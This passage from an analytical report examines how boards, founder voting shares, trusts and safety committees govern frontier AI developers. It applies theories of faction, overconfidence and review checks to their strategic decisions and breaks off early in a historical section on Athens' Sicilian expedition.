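# Internal governance failures at frontier AI developers: faction, overconfidence and weak checks in strategic decisions

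## Who decides at a frontier AI developer, and what counts as a governance failure

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Internal governance is the system of people and rules inside such a company that determines who can make a decision, who can stop it, and who can remove the people who made it. At all five companies, a few founders, executives and directors choose what to train, when to release it and what to promise governments, and their choices affect many people besides shareholders. A governance failure, roughly, occurs when that system lets the company attempt more than it can safely carry out.

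### What directors, chief executives and founders can do

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the business. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest commitments. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and has considerable influence over what the board hears. A board committee is a small group of directors with a defined task, such as audit, pay or safety. It has only the powers that the board, the company's charter or a contract gives it.

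Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes, usually ten per share, while the public buys shares with one vote each. The board normally keeps the formal right to dismiss the founder, but a founder who holds most of the votes does not need to persuade the directors because he can replace them. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, described this as the usual arrangement in an interview for *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026).

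Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deliberating properly before they vote, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interest ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, American courts seldom second-guess a choice that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith, even if it lost a great deal of money. Developers differ in which interests their directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary company must mainly serve the shareholders' financial interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must balance the shareholders' interests with that purpose. Directors of a nonprofit must serve its mission.

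### Control at the five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body that ordinary companies lack. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the group. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At the other three developers, control depends only on share ownership.

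| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can overrule the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints all of them | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing directors; its Safety and Security Committee, by halting a release |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, with the co-founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The company's board | The Trust, by replacing its four directors; the co-founders, on matters that go to a general shareholder vote |
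| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's founders, if they vote together and carry a majority |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | The board in law, though Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes | Holders of the super-voting shares, in effect Musk | Musk |

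OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. It had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to that plan and set conditions for the one that replaced it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out largely overlapping conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it must approve in writing any change to the mission, any sale of the company and almost any new shares that carry a vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.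 The Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the company's actions in this area and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

These powers are strong on paper but have some gaps. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation as able to replace the company's directors at any time. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group critical of the change, cites corporate filings showing that two thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held about 26% of the equity at the time. If votes follow equity, the other shareholders would need roughly nine in ten of their own votes to remove a director without it. That would be difficult, but the possibility could still make directors wary of displeasing investors. The Foundation's control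 also lasts only as long as it keeps its special class of shares. The California terms let the Foundation's own board decide whether to keep them, subject to 21 days' notice to the Attorney General before the main changes.

The larger weakness is that the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In November 2025 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on the Foundation's board, so he has a vote on the board that appoints the directors who could dismiss him. The attorneys general required directors with both roles to attend yearly training on their duties, which the company's compliance officer helps give, and required a second director to serve on the Foundation's board alone within a year. By September 2026 OpenAI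 had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The company had added two people to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose firms are OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which brings the number of separate directors to the two that Delaware required.

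The nonprofit's board showed that it had some control in 2023 when it dismissed Altman, if only for a few days. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen therefore overstated the problem when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the ground that it had never imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A more specific worry is the Foundation's financial interest. It receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, and Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the overseer its own reason to favour speed.

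Anthropic restricts who elects most of its directors, rather than what they may consider on safety, as OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a special share that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority was four of seven directors when the company listed on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the other three seats. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the public can buy only one of the five classes of stock. The directors must balance shareholders'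 financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, so they may weigh money against safety, which OpenAI's directors may not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cannot decide alone how to use the founders' share. Each co-founder has one vote and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders. The arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust's power is in choosing directors, so it would need to elect people willing to dismiss him.

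It is less clear who has the final say if the founders and the Trust disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who analyzed the filing at length, reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the Trust can resist public investors, and probably the founders alone, but not the founders and employees together, which is when an outside check would matter most. The founders also help choose board candidates. Because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, it does not need an independent nominating committee, and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A separate safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

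Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and no outside trust or nonprofit has a right to appoint or remove either of them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held around half of Alphabet's votes together. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is founder, chairman and chief executive, and he controls the shareholder vote. Meta's super-voting shares originally went to a wider group of early holders, as Wang and Binnie recount, but control became more concentrated as the early investors sold. Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting, but Zuckerberg can vote them down. For years Meta resisted activists who used such proposals to raise children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits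 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Musk's position is the strongest of all. He merged xAI into his rocket company in 2026, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names him as chief executive of the resulting Texas corporation. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* puts his share of the votes at roughly 85% and of the super-voting class at about 94%. Under the terms that Wang and Binnie reported in April, only that class can remove him, so SpaceX's directors lack even the formal right to remove the chief executive that Meta's directors have. Bebchuk called the provision uncommon. In July 2025, Musk had told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX shareholders also cannot sue unless they together hold at least 3%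 of the stock, which is worth some $53 billion at the $1.77 trillion offer valuation.

One person can settle a contested question at xAI or Meta, and two people could come close to doing so at Alphabet. At Anthropic, four co-founders can decide most shareholder votes, while the trustees choose most of the board. At OpenAI, the decision requires a majority of the Foundation's board, and most of its members are also directors of the company they oversee. Staff who threaten to leave, or a chief executive who decides what reaches the board, may sometimes have more influence than the people with formal power.

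### Strategic decisions, overreach and the other basic terms

A strategic decision commits the whole organisation and is hard to reverse, such as a release, a large training run, a change of legal structure or the removal of a chief executive. Anthropic's contracts for computing power also qualify. The Tech Portal reports that when Anthropic listed, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the company's annualised third-quarter revenue.

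Overreach means committing to more than the organisation's information and resources justified at the time, whatever the outcome. The figures above do not show whether Anthropic has overreached. Its revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter, so a commitment that is very large relative to this year's sales may be modest relative to sales in 2028. Whether it overreached depends on what its leaders had good reason to believe about future demand when they signed the contracts, and on how easily they could get out of them.

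A faction is a group inside an organisation that acts together for an aim of its own. The term is neutral here and applies both to safety researchers who jointly push for a delay and to product managers who jointly push for an early launch. Overconfidence can mean rating one's ability or chances too high, as when a chief executive announces a launch date three months earlier than the work can be ready. It can also mean holding a forecast with more certainty than the evidence allows, as when someone names a sensible date but allows only a week for slippage after earlier launches slipped by months.

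An internal check is a person, body or rule inside the company that can stop, delay or reverse its leaders' decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example. The term excludes advisers who can only object, and the attorneys general, who are outside the company. A governance failure is, more precisely, a case of overreach in which the company had, or could easily have obtained, information that would have supported a smaller or later commitment, but nobody with the power to act on it did so.

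### Why outcomes are a poor guide

Suppose a developer releases a model after skipping half of its planned safety tests, although its own staff put the chance of serious harm at one in ten. The executives who pushed for the early date accepted that risk, so their decision was reckless even if no harm follows and they look far-sighted.

A harmless release is only weak evidence that the decision behind it was careful. Suppose a careful release has a 1% chance of causing harm and a reckless one has a 10% chance, and an observer initially thinks a given release is equally likely to be either. After a harmless release, the observer should lower the probability of recklessness only from 50% to about 48%. A harmful release is much stronger evidence and would raise the probability to about 91%, though one harmful release in eleven would still come from a careful developer.

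The people inside the company face the same problem, with worse consequences. If they treat the harmless release as proof of their judgment, they will skip the tests again. If each such release has an independent one-in-ten risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over seven releases is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Each harmless release before the first serious harm would make skipping the tests look safer.

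Judging the decision itself requires finding out what the decision-makers knew, which alternatives they considered, who objected and what happened to the objection. Companies rarely publish this, so outsiders learn it mostly from lawsuits, leaks and accident reports. For example, some of what the public knows about how OpenAI's safety committee works comes from Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. The record therefore contains far more decisions that led to trouble than reckless ones that happened to turn out well, or careful ones that nobody had reason to investigate.

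### Three claims to test

Explanations of overreach at frontier developers tend to combine three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

One claim is that factions push organisations to overreach, though they can also hold a company back. To support this claim, the evidence has to show that a group's pressure produced a larger or earlier commitment than the company would otherwise have made, not just that the company had factions and later overreached. Pressure from rivals is the obvious alternative explanation, because a company without factions might still rush a release to keep up with a competitor.

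Leaders may also be overconfident, but bold decisions alone do not establish this. A founder may correctly judge that a project will probably fail and go ahead anyway, because he will collect much of the gain while others bear most of the loss. Better forecasting would not change his decision, because the problem is his incentives. Good evidence of overconfidence comes from comparing many of the leaders' predictions, and how confident they were in each, with what happened.

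The last claim is that internal checks fail to stop faction or overconfidence. At SpaceX, nobody inside the company can remove Musk against his will, so the claim depends on whether anything short of removal restrains him. At OpenAI and Anthropic the checks exist, so it depends on whether the people who hold them have the information, independence and will to use them. If a committee has never blocked a release, it is hard to tell whether the check works. Managers may anticipate its objections and fix problems first, or the committee may never have looked closely enough to object.

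## Theories of faction, overconfidence and weak checks

The theories behind these three claims are older than the AI industry. Scholars of firms and governments explained how factions can push an organisation too far. Economists and engineers who studied auctions, takeovers and investment choices explained how honest estimates lead people to pay too much, and how overconfidence adds to the problem. The best-known model of checks began as a comparison of market and planned economies. None of these theories depends on anyone being malicious or stupid. They point to different remedies, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

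### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, investors, suppliers and customers who want different things. March proposed the idea in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962), and the two developed it in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Economists, by contrast, often write about a firm as if it were one person who wants profit. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," Cyert and March wrote. To them, what outsiders call the firm's goals are the terms on which the coalition's members currently agree to work together.

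March thought that owners could not settle the conflict just by paying everyone else to pursue the owners' aim, and he described the executive as a political broker. People who work for a firm also care about what it does, so they bargain for money and for policies such as a research budget, a launch date or a promise to stay out of some line of business. Cyert and March counted both money and policy concessions as "side payments" that keep members in the coalition.

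The concessions need not be consistent. Cyert and March argued that firms often live with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time. Suppose that in January a developer's leaders promise the product group 40% of next year's computing power. In May they promise the researchers 40% for a large training run, and in September they promise the safety group 30%. Each promise ends a dispute, but together they add up to 110%, and nobody has to deal with the shortfall until the year begins.

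Spare resources, which Cyert and March called organisational slack, hide the problem for a while. A company that has just raised a lot of money can buy more chips and keep all three promises. That suggests a well-funded company can go on making incompatible commitments for longer than a poor one, and will have more of them outstanding when growth slows.

The main weakness of the coalition theory is that it does not predict the outcome of the bargaining. A group whose members must all be satisfied might agree to do too much, but it might equally agree on a timid compromise or fail to agree at all. The theory gives a reason to look for bargains behind a strategic decision, but explaining overreach requires a more specific account of who bargains and who bears the consequences.

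### Bargaining among officials

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, applied a similar idea to governments in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). In October 1962, American reconnaissance found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained that choice in three ways, each directing attention to different evidence.

Graham Allison called the usual explanation of the American blockade in the Cuban missile crisis the rational policy model. It treats the United States as a single decision-maker that chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. In his organisation process model, the choice depended on what large organisations were able to do. Leaders choose from the plans and estimates that those organisations supply, and the Air Force would not promise that a limited strike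 would destroy every missile. In his bureaucratic politics model, the blockade emerged from argument and alliances among officials who each saw a different side of the problem. President Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike and the military chiefs pressed for one, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, argued against a surprise attack.

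In the bureaucratic politics model, an official's position on an issue depends partly on the office they hold. A company's heads of product and safety are therefore likely to disagree about a release date even if they are equally well informed and public-spirited. Procedure also matters because it determines who takes part. If the head of safety attends the meeting that sets the release date, the agreement will probably differ from the one the others would reach without her and show her afterwards.

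Critics doubted that the bargaining mattered as much as Allison supposed. Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that a president has more power than the other bargainers because he appoints most of them, decides which of them to listen to, and can take charge of any question he cares about. The objection is stronger for a company whose founder controls the shareholder votes. If Mark Zuckerberg wants a particular release at Meta, his subordinates can at most bargain over what to recommend to him.

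The model is also hard to refute, because an observer can describe almost any outcome afterward as the result of somebody's bargaining. Allison revised his book on the crisis with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. A useful test would need a prediction made in advance, for instance that a particular change in who attends a meeting will change the decision.

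### Vote trading and overexpansion

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until the expansion harms them. He tested three explanations: that states respond to real outside threats, that their leaders misperceive the situation, and that coalitions at home push them into it. His five cases were Germany in the early twentieth century, Japan between the world wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States during the Cold War. He found the most support for the explanation based on domestic coalitions.

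Snyder argues that a few groups, such as a navy or an industry with interests abroad, receive most of the benefits of expansion, while the whole country bears the burden. No such group can usually get its programme adopted alone, so the groups trade support, which is called logrolling. Imperial Germany was his clearest example. The navy's building programme alienated Britain, the landowners' tariffs on grain alienated Russia, and the army's war plan required a rapid offensive. As Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's “Myths of Empire” (1)* explains the argument, the danger of war against several great powers at once came from combining the demands of groups that did not individually want war.

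Suppose, for example, that three factions each have one vote and a favourite project. Each project gives its sponsor 10 units of benefit and takes 4 units from every faction, including the sponsor.

| Projects that go ahead | Faction A | Faction B | Faction C | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's only | +6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| A's and B's | +2 | +2 | −8 | −4 |
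| All three | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Judged on its own merits, each project loses by two votes to one, which is the right result because it costs 12 in total and brings in 10. But if A and B agree to vote for each other's projects, both pass. A and B gain 2 each, C loses 8, and the organisation loses 4. If C joins the deal, every faction loses 2, which C still prefers to being left out.

Vote trading alone does not explain why A and B would let C in, since doing so turns a gain of 2 into a loss of 2 for each of them. They must have some reason to fear leaving C out, such as a threat by C's members to resign, talk to the press or stop cooperating. If that would reduce the payoffs to A and B by more than 4 each, they do better to approve C's project. In Snyder's account, the statesmen leading the ruling coalition had to reconcile the programmes of its member groups, and March's executive has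 much the same job.

Once all three projects are under way, everyone would be better off if the factions cancelled all of them. But if a faction cancels only its own project, its loss rises from 2 to 8. Only a joint agreement, or a leader who considers the total and can refuse all three projects, would end them.

Snyder thought that the arguments used to sell such deals made them harder to undo. Each group claimed that the nation's security depended on expansion, because few people would support a programme that openly served the navy or the steel industry. In time many of the people who made these claims, and much of the public, came to believe them and saw setbacks as reasons to try harder. Similarly, a team in a company might first cite a competitor's progress to argue for its budget and later be unable to imagine slowing down.

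Logrolling is not always harmful. If each project in the example were worth 13 to its sponsor instead of 10, the other two factions would still vote it down if it came up alone, although the organisation would gain 1 from it. Trading votes would get all three projects through and leave each faction 1 better off. The trade does damage only when the projects cost more in total than they bring in, which here means each is worth less than 12. Evidence that groups inside a company traded support is therefore not enough to establish overreach.

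A further objection to Snyder is that the effects of outside pressure can look similar to those of faction. A country with hostile neighbours may arm quickly because it needs to, and the groups that profit will approve. Pressure from rivals also makes the two causes hard to tell apart at AI developers.

### The winner's curse and Roll's hubris hypothesis

Factions can lead to overreach even if everyone forecasts accurately. In theories of overconfidence, by contrast, the leader may want what is best for the whole organisation and still misjudge a project's value. These theories build on a statistical effect that does not depend on personality.

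Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), after finding that oil companies had earned disappointing returns on drilling rights they bought at auction. Suppose five companies bid for rights that are worth 100. Their estimates are correct on average, with a standard error of 10, so about two thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. The highest of the five will average about 112, so if every company bids its own estimate, the winner will overpay by about 12 on average. A bidder that understands this can avoid the loss by bidding less than its estimate.

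Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, applied the same reasoning to companies that buy other companies. Suppose the target is publicly traded, its market price is right, and a merger would create no new value. A potential buyer's own valuation may still be too high or too low. If it is below the market price, the buyer makes no offer, because the target's shareholders would refuse it, and nobody learns of the mistake. If it is above the market price, the buyer may offer a premium. The bids that people see therefore come from valuations that were too high. With a market price of 100 and a standard error of 10, the valuations above 100 average about 108, so a buyer with such a valuation would, on average, be willing to pay about 8 more than the target is worth.

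An experienced buyer should learn to distrust a valuation that is above the market's. Roll argues that many do not because most executives make only a few large acquisitions in a career, which gives them little chance to learn, and because hubris leads them to believe that they are right and the market is wrong. If this explanation is correct, the target's shareholders should gain from a takeover and the buyer's shareholders should lose, with little or no combined gain.

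Executives who knowingly overpay to run a bigger company at the shareholders' expense would produce much the same pattern. It is hard to distinguish that motive from hubris using share prices alone, so researchers who later tested Roll's idea on company data looked for signs of what the executives believed. Roll's assumption that mergers create no value is also a simplification. If two companies are worth more together, some premium is justified, and the question is how large it should be.

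The chief executive of an AI developer decides on a very large training run or a change of legal structure only a few times, as with takeovers, so he has few chances to find out how good his judgement is. Unlike takeovers, these strategic decisions usually have no market price to compare his estimate with.

### Disappointment without bias

An organisation can suffer from an effect like the winner's curse without rival bidders, just by choosing among its own options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

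The true value of an option here means what a complete analysis would find, given unlimited time and money. A company might spend $50,000 on a consultant's estimate when finding the true value would cost millions. Suppose a developer considers five projects, each truly worth 100, and estimates each with a standard error of 10. The estimates are right on average, but some will be too high and others too low. The company picks the project that looks best, which is probably one it has overestimated. The winning estimate averages about 112 but the project delivers 100 on average, so the company is typically disappointed by about 12, even though nobody exaggerated anything.

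Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, goes through Smith and Winkler's figures and gives a short proof that holds in general:

1. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen one, and the option with the highest true value the best one. They may or may not be the same.
2. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because otherwise the company would not have chosen it.
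3. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
4. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own.
5. If estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good, it is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Considering many ideas is otherwise good practice, but a company that does so needs to discount its estimate for the winner more heavily than one that considers few.

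The effect is smaller if the options really differ, because the company is then more likely to pick the best one on its merits. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They later corrected a simulation error that had understated the disappointment (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For three options truly worth 90, 100 and 110, again with a standard error of 10, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 5.4, not the 2.2 first reported.

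The overestimate is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the option with the higher estimate looks better than it is by 5 on average. If the errors are always the same, because both estimates rest on one forecast of demand, the overestimate averages zero. But when that forecast is wrong, every estimate is wrong in the same way, so the company can't detect the error by comparing the options.

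Smith and Winkler proposed pulling each estimate back towards the average value of similar past projects, so that companies are not disappointed on average. The correction should be larger when the estimate is less reliable or when such projects vary less in value. Suppose that past projects were worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that new estimates also have a standard error of 10. Each estimate should then be moved halfway back to 100. The highest of five such estimates would be about 116 on average, and a company with that estimate should expect the project to be worth 108.

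Overconfidence makes this adjustment too small. A leader who believes that his estimates have a standard error of 5 instead of 10 will go only a fifth of the way back, to about 113. Suppose the company also has an alternative that is certain to be worth 110. A leader who knows how uncertain his estimate is will take the alternative, because he values the risky project at only 108. The overconfident leader will commit the company to the risky project, even though he has the same information and aims and his estimate is no more biased.

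Overestimating one's chances adds to the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest estimate. If the leader in the example with five equal projects adds 10 to every estimate, the highest estimate averages about 122, and the average disappointment rises from 12 to 22.

Ben-Haim notes that this remedy can be hard to apply because it is often unclear where the information about comparable projects should come from. An oil company has records of hundreds of wells, but a developer about to train a model larger than any before it has only a few roughly similar cases, and its leader can always argue, sometimes correctly, that this project is different.

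The optimizer's curse also means that outsiders cannot infer that a company's leaders are overconfident just because its chosen projects regularly turn out worse than it forecast. Careful and unbiased leaders would have the same record if they took the highest estimate at face value. That would still be a mistake, but a director who asked how many options they had considered could correct it without replacing anyone.

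### How checks combine

Whether a faction or an overconfident leader gets a bad project through depends partly on who else has to approve it. In the standard model, from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), all reviewers sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones, and the number of mistakes depends on how the reviewers are arranged.

They compared two simple arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In what they called a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone, so a project that one rejects can still go to the other. They had in mind a state bureaucracy and a market in which competing firms consider the same idea, but they noted that the analysis also applies inside large companies.

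Suppose one reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 64% of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) pass. If either reviewer's approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the error rates are the same as with one reviewer.

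The last two columns below apply this to a company that considers 100 projects, half of them good. Each good project that goes ahead gains 1.

| Arrangement | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net gain if each bad project loses 1 | Net gain if each bad project loses 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25 | −110 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must agree | 64% | 9% | 27.5 | −13 |
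| Two independent reviewers, either is enough | 96% | 51% | 22.5 | −207 |
| Two reviewers, the second copies the first | 80% | 30% | 25 | −110 |

The choice of rule matters only for projects on which the reviewers disagree. In this example, they disagree on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that the company should require both approvals if these disputed projects lose money overall, and only one if they make money.

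Requiring the second approval stops more good projects, lowering the share that pass from 80% to 64%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes and the mix of projects. If 90 of the 100 projects are good and a bad one loses only 1, requiring the second approval reduces the net gain from 69 to about 57. A company that makes mostly sound, reversible decisions is therefore right to keep its checks light.

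If a bad project instead does ten times as much damage as a good one brings benefit, and half the projects are bad, two independent reviewers still leave the company with a loss of 13. A third required approval produces a gain of about 12, and a fourth raises it to about 16. Even with stakes this high, adding vetoes eventually does more harm than good. A fifth lowers the gain to about 15, because by then the company is blocking two thirds of its good projects and has almost no bad ones left to catch.

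A company can reduce both kinds of mistake by having several people judge every project and taking a majority vote. With three independent reviewers of the same quality, about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones get a majority. With nine, the figures are 98% and 10%. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argued that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions, and that only the cost prevents it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed that raising the number of votes a given committee requires for approval always means approving fewer bad projects but rejecting more good ones.

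All these figures hold only if the reviewers judge independently, and inside a company they often will not. They may read the same briefing, written by the project's supporters, or the second reviewer may assume that the first would have noticed any serious problem. One reviewer might also follow another because of groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to seek agreement at the expense of testing its plan. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, 19.5% of bad projects get through, more than twice the 9% that would get through if the two always judged independently.

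A second check can also weaken the first. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a hierarchy should rationally set a lower standard than reviewers who can each approve a project alone, because each knows that somebody else will review it too. Suppose two reviewers relax until each passes 90% of good projects and 50% of bad ones. Together they pass 81% and 25%, hardly better than the 80% and 30% that one careful reviewer passes. In one case that Sah and Stiglitz solved exactly, with a poor enough mix of projects, the best policy for a hierarchy was to have one reviewer strict enough to stop every bad project, which made the other redundant. Standards may also slip for less rational reasons, as in the normalisation of deviance, where people come to accept warning signs because nothing has gone wrong so far.

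The results depend a good deal on whether reviewers' standards are fixed. If they are fixed, a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers adjust their standards in the same exactly solved example, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. The model is therefore more useful for showing what determines the value of a check than for proving that one structure is best.

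The biggest limitation of Sah and Stiglitz's model for the study of internal governance is that it leaves out politics. They stated that committee members share the same objectives and differ only in judgement, which excludes a reviewer who belongs to the faction that wants the project or whose job depends on the leader who proposed it. The model also leaves out leaders who try again after a rejection. If an executive can take a project that one committee has rejected to a second committee, the project needs approval from only one of them instead of both, and the chance that a bad project passes rises from 9% to 51%.

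The model also shows, however, a limit to what any one company's checks can do. Sah and Stiglitz noted that large firms are often hierarchies inside, while the market they compete in works like a polyarchy. Suppose that each of five AI developers requires two independent reviewers to agree, so that each developer has only a 9% chance of approving a given dangerous release. If the five companies judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 38% (1 − 0.91⁵). Better checks at one developer would reduce the risk from that developer's models, but much of the total risk would remain.

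### How to tell the explanations apart

If factions are responsible, participants should think the whole plan is too large while defending their own part of it. The plan should look like a bundle of separate demands and grow when the leader needs another group's support. Replacing the chief executive would not help much if the successor depended on the same groups. Better forecasts would not help much either, since the factions in the vote-trading example already know exactly what the projects cost.

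An overconfident leader can be expected to believe in the whole plan and be willing to risk his own money on it. His forecasts should be too high even for projects the company rejected, whereas the optimizer's curse alone affects only the forecasts for projects it chose. Estimates for rejected projects are therefore unusually valuable evidence, although companies seldom track how those projects would have done. An overconfident chief executive who moves to another company should also make the same kind of mistake there.

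The theory of checks predicts that the same people, judging the same projects, will make different mistakes under different rules. If a company changes from requiring one approval to requiring two, fewer bad projects and fewer good ones should go ahead. Adding a committee that relies on the existing committee's information should change very little. Theories of faction and overconfidence give no reason to expect the exact number and independence of reviewers to matter this much.

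The remedies sometimes conflict. Someone with authority over the whole organisation can refuse a bad bargain among factions, but concentrating authority also removes protection against that person's own mistakes. Musk has less need than most chief executives to make concessions to factions, but nobody at SpaceX can formally overrule him if he overestimates a project. Dividing authority among several people protects against one person's error if they judge independently, but it also lets each of them use their share of it to bargain.

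More than one explanation may be true of the same decision. In the vote-trading example, suppose the leader reconciling the three factions believes that each project will cost every faction 3, when the true cost is 4. Approving everything then appears to leave each faction 1 better off and the company 3 better off. The leader sees no conflict between keeping the peace and doing what is best for the company, and approves a plan that leaves it 6 worse off. An investigator might blame faction after reading a record of the bargaining, or overconfidence after reading the leader's forecasts. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse the plan could have stopped it by checking the cost estimate.

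## Historical cases: Athens in 415 BC, the Bay of Pigs and Challenger

Historians know unusually well how Athens decided to invade Sicily in 415 BC, how the Kennedy administration decided to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. All three decisions ended in disaster, and scholars have used each to explain why capable people attempt too much. Later researchers have disputed those explanations, often arguing that the people involved were more reasonable than the first accounts suggested.

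### The Athenian vote to invade Sicily

By 415 BC Athens and Sparta had been in an uneasy peace for six years. Egesta, an Athenian ally in Sicily, asked for help in a war against a neighbour backed by Syracuse, the island's largest city. According to Thucydides in *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian assembly, a mass meeting of citizens, first sent envoys to find out whether Egesta could pay for the war as it promised. They returned in the spring with sixty talents of silver (a month's pay for sixty ships) and a false report that the temples and treasury held plenty more. The assembly voted to send sixty ships under the generals Alcibiades, Nicias and Lamachus.

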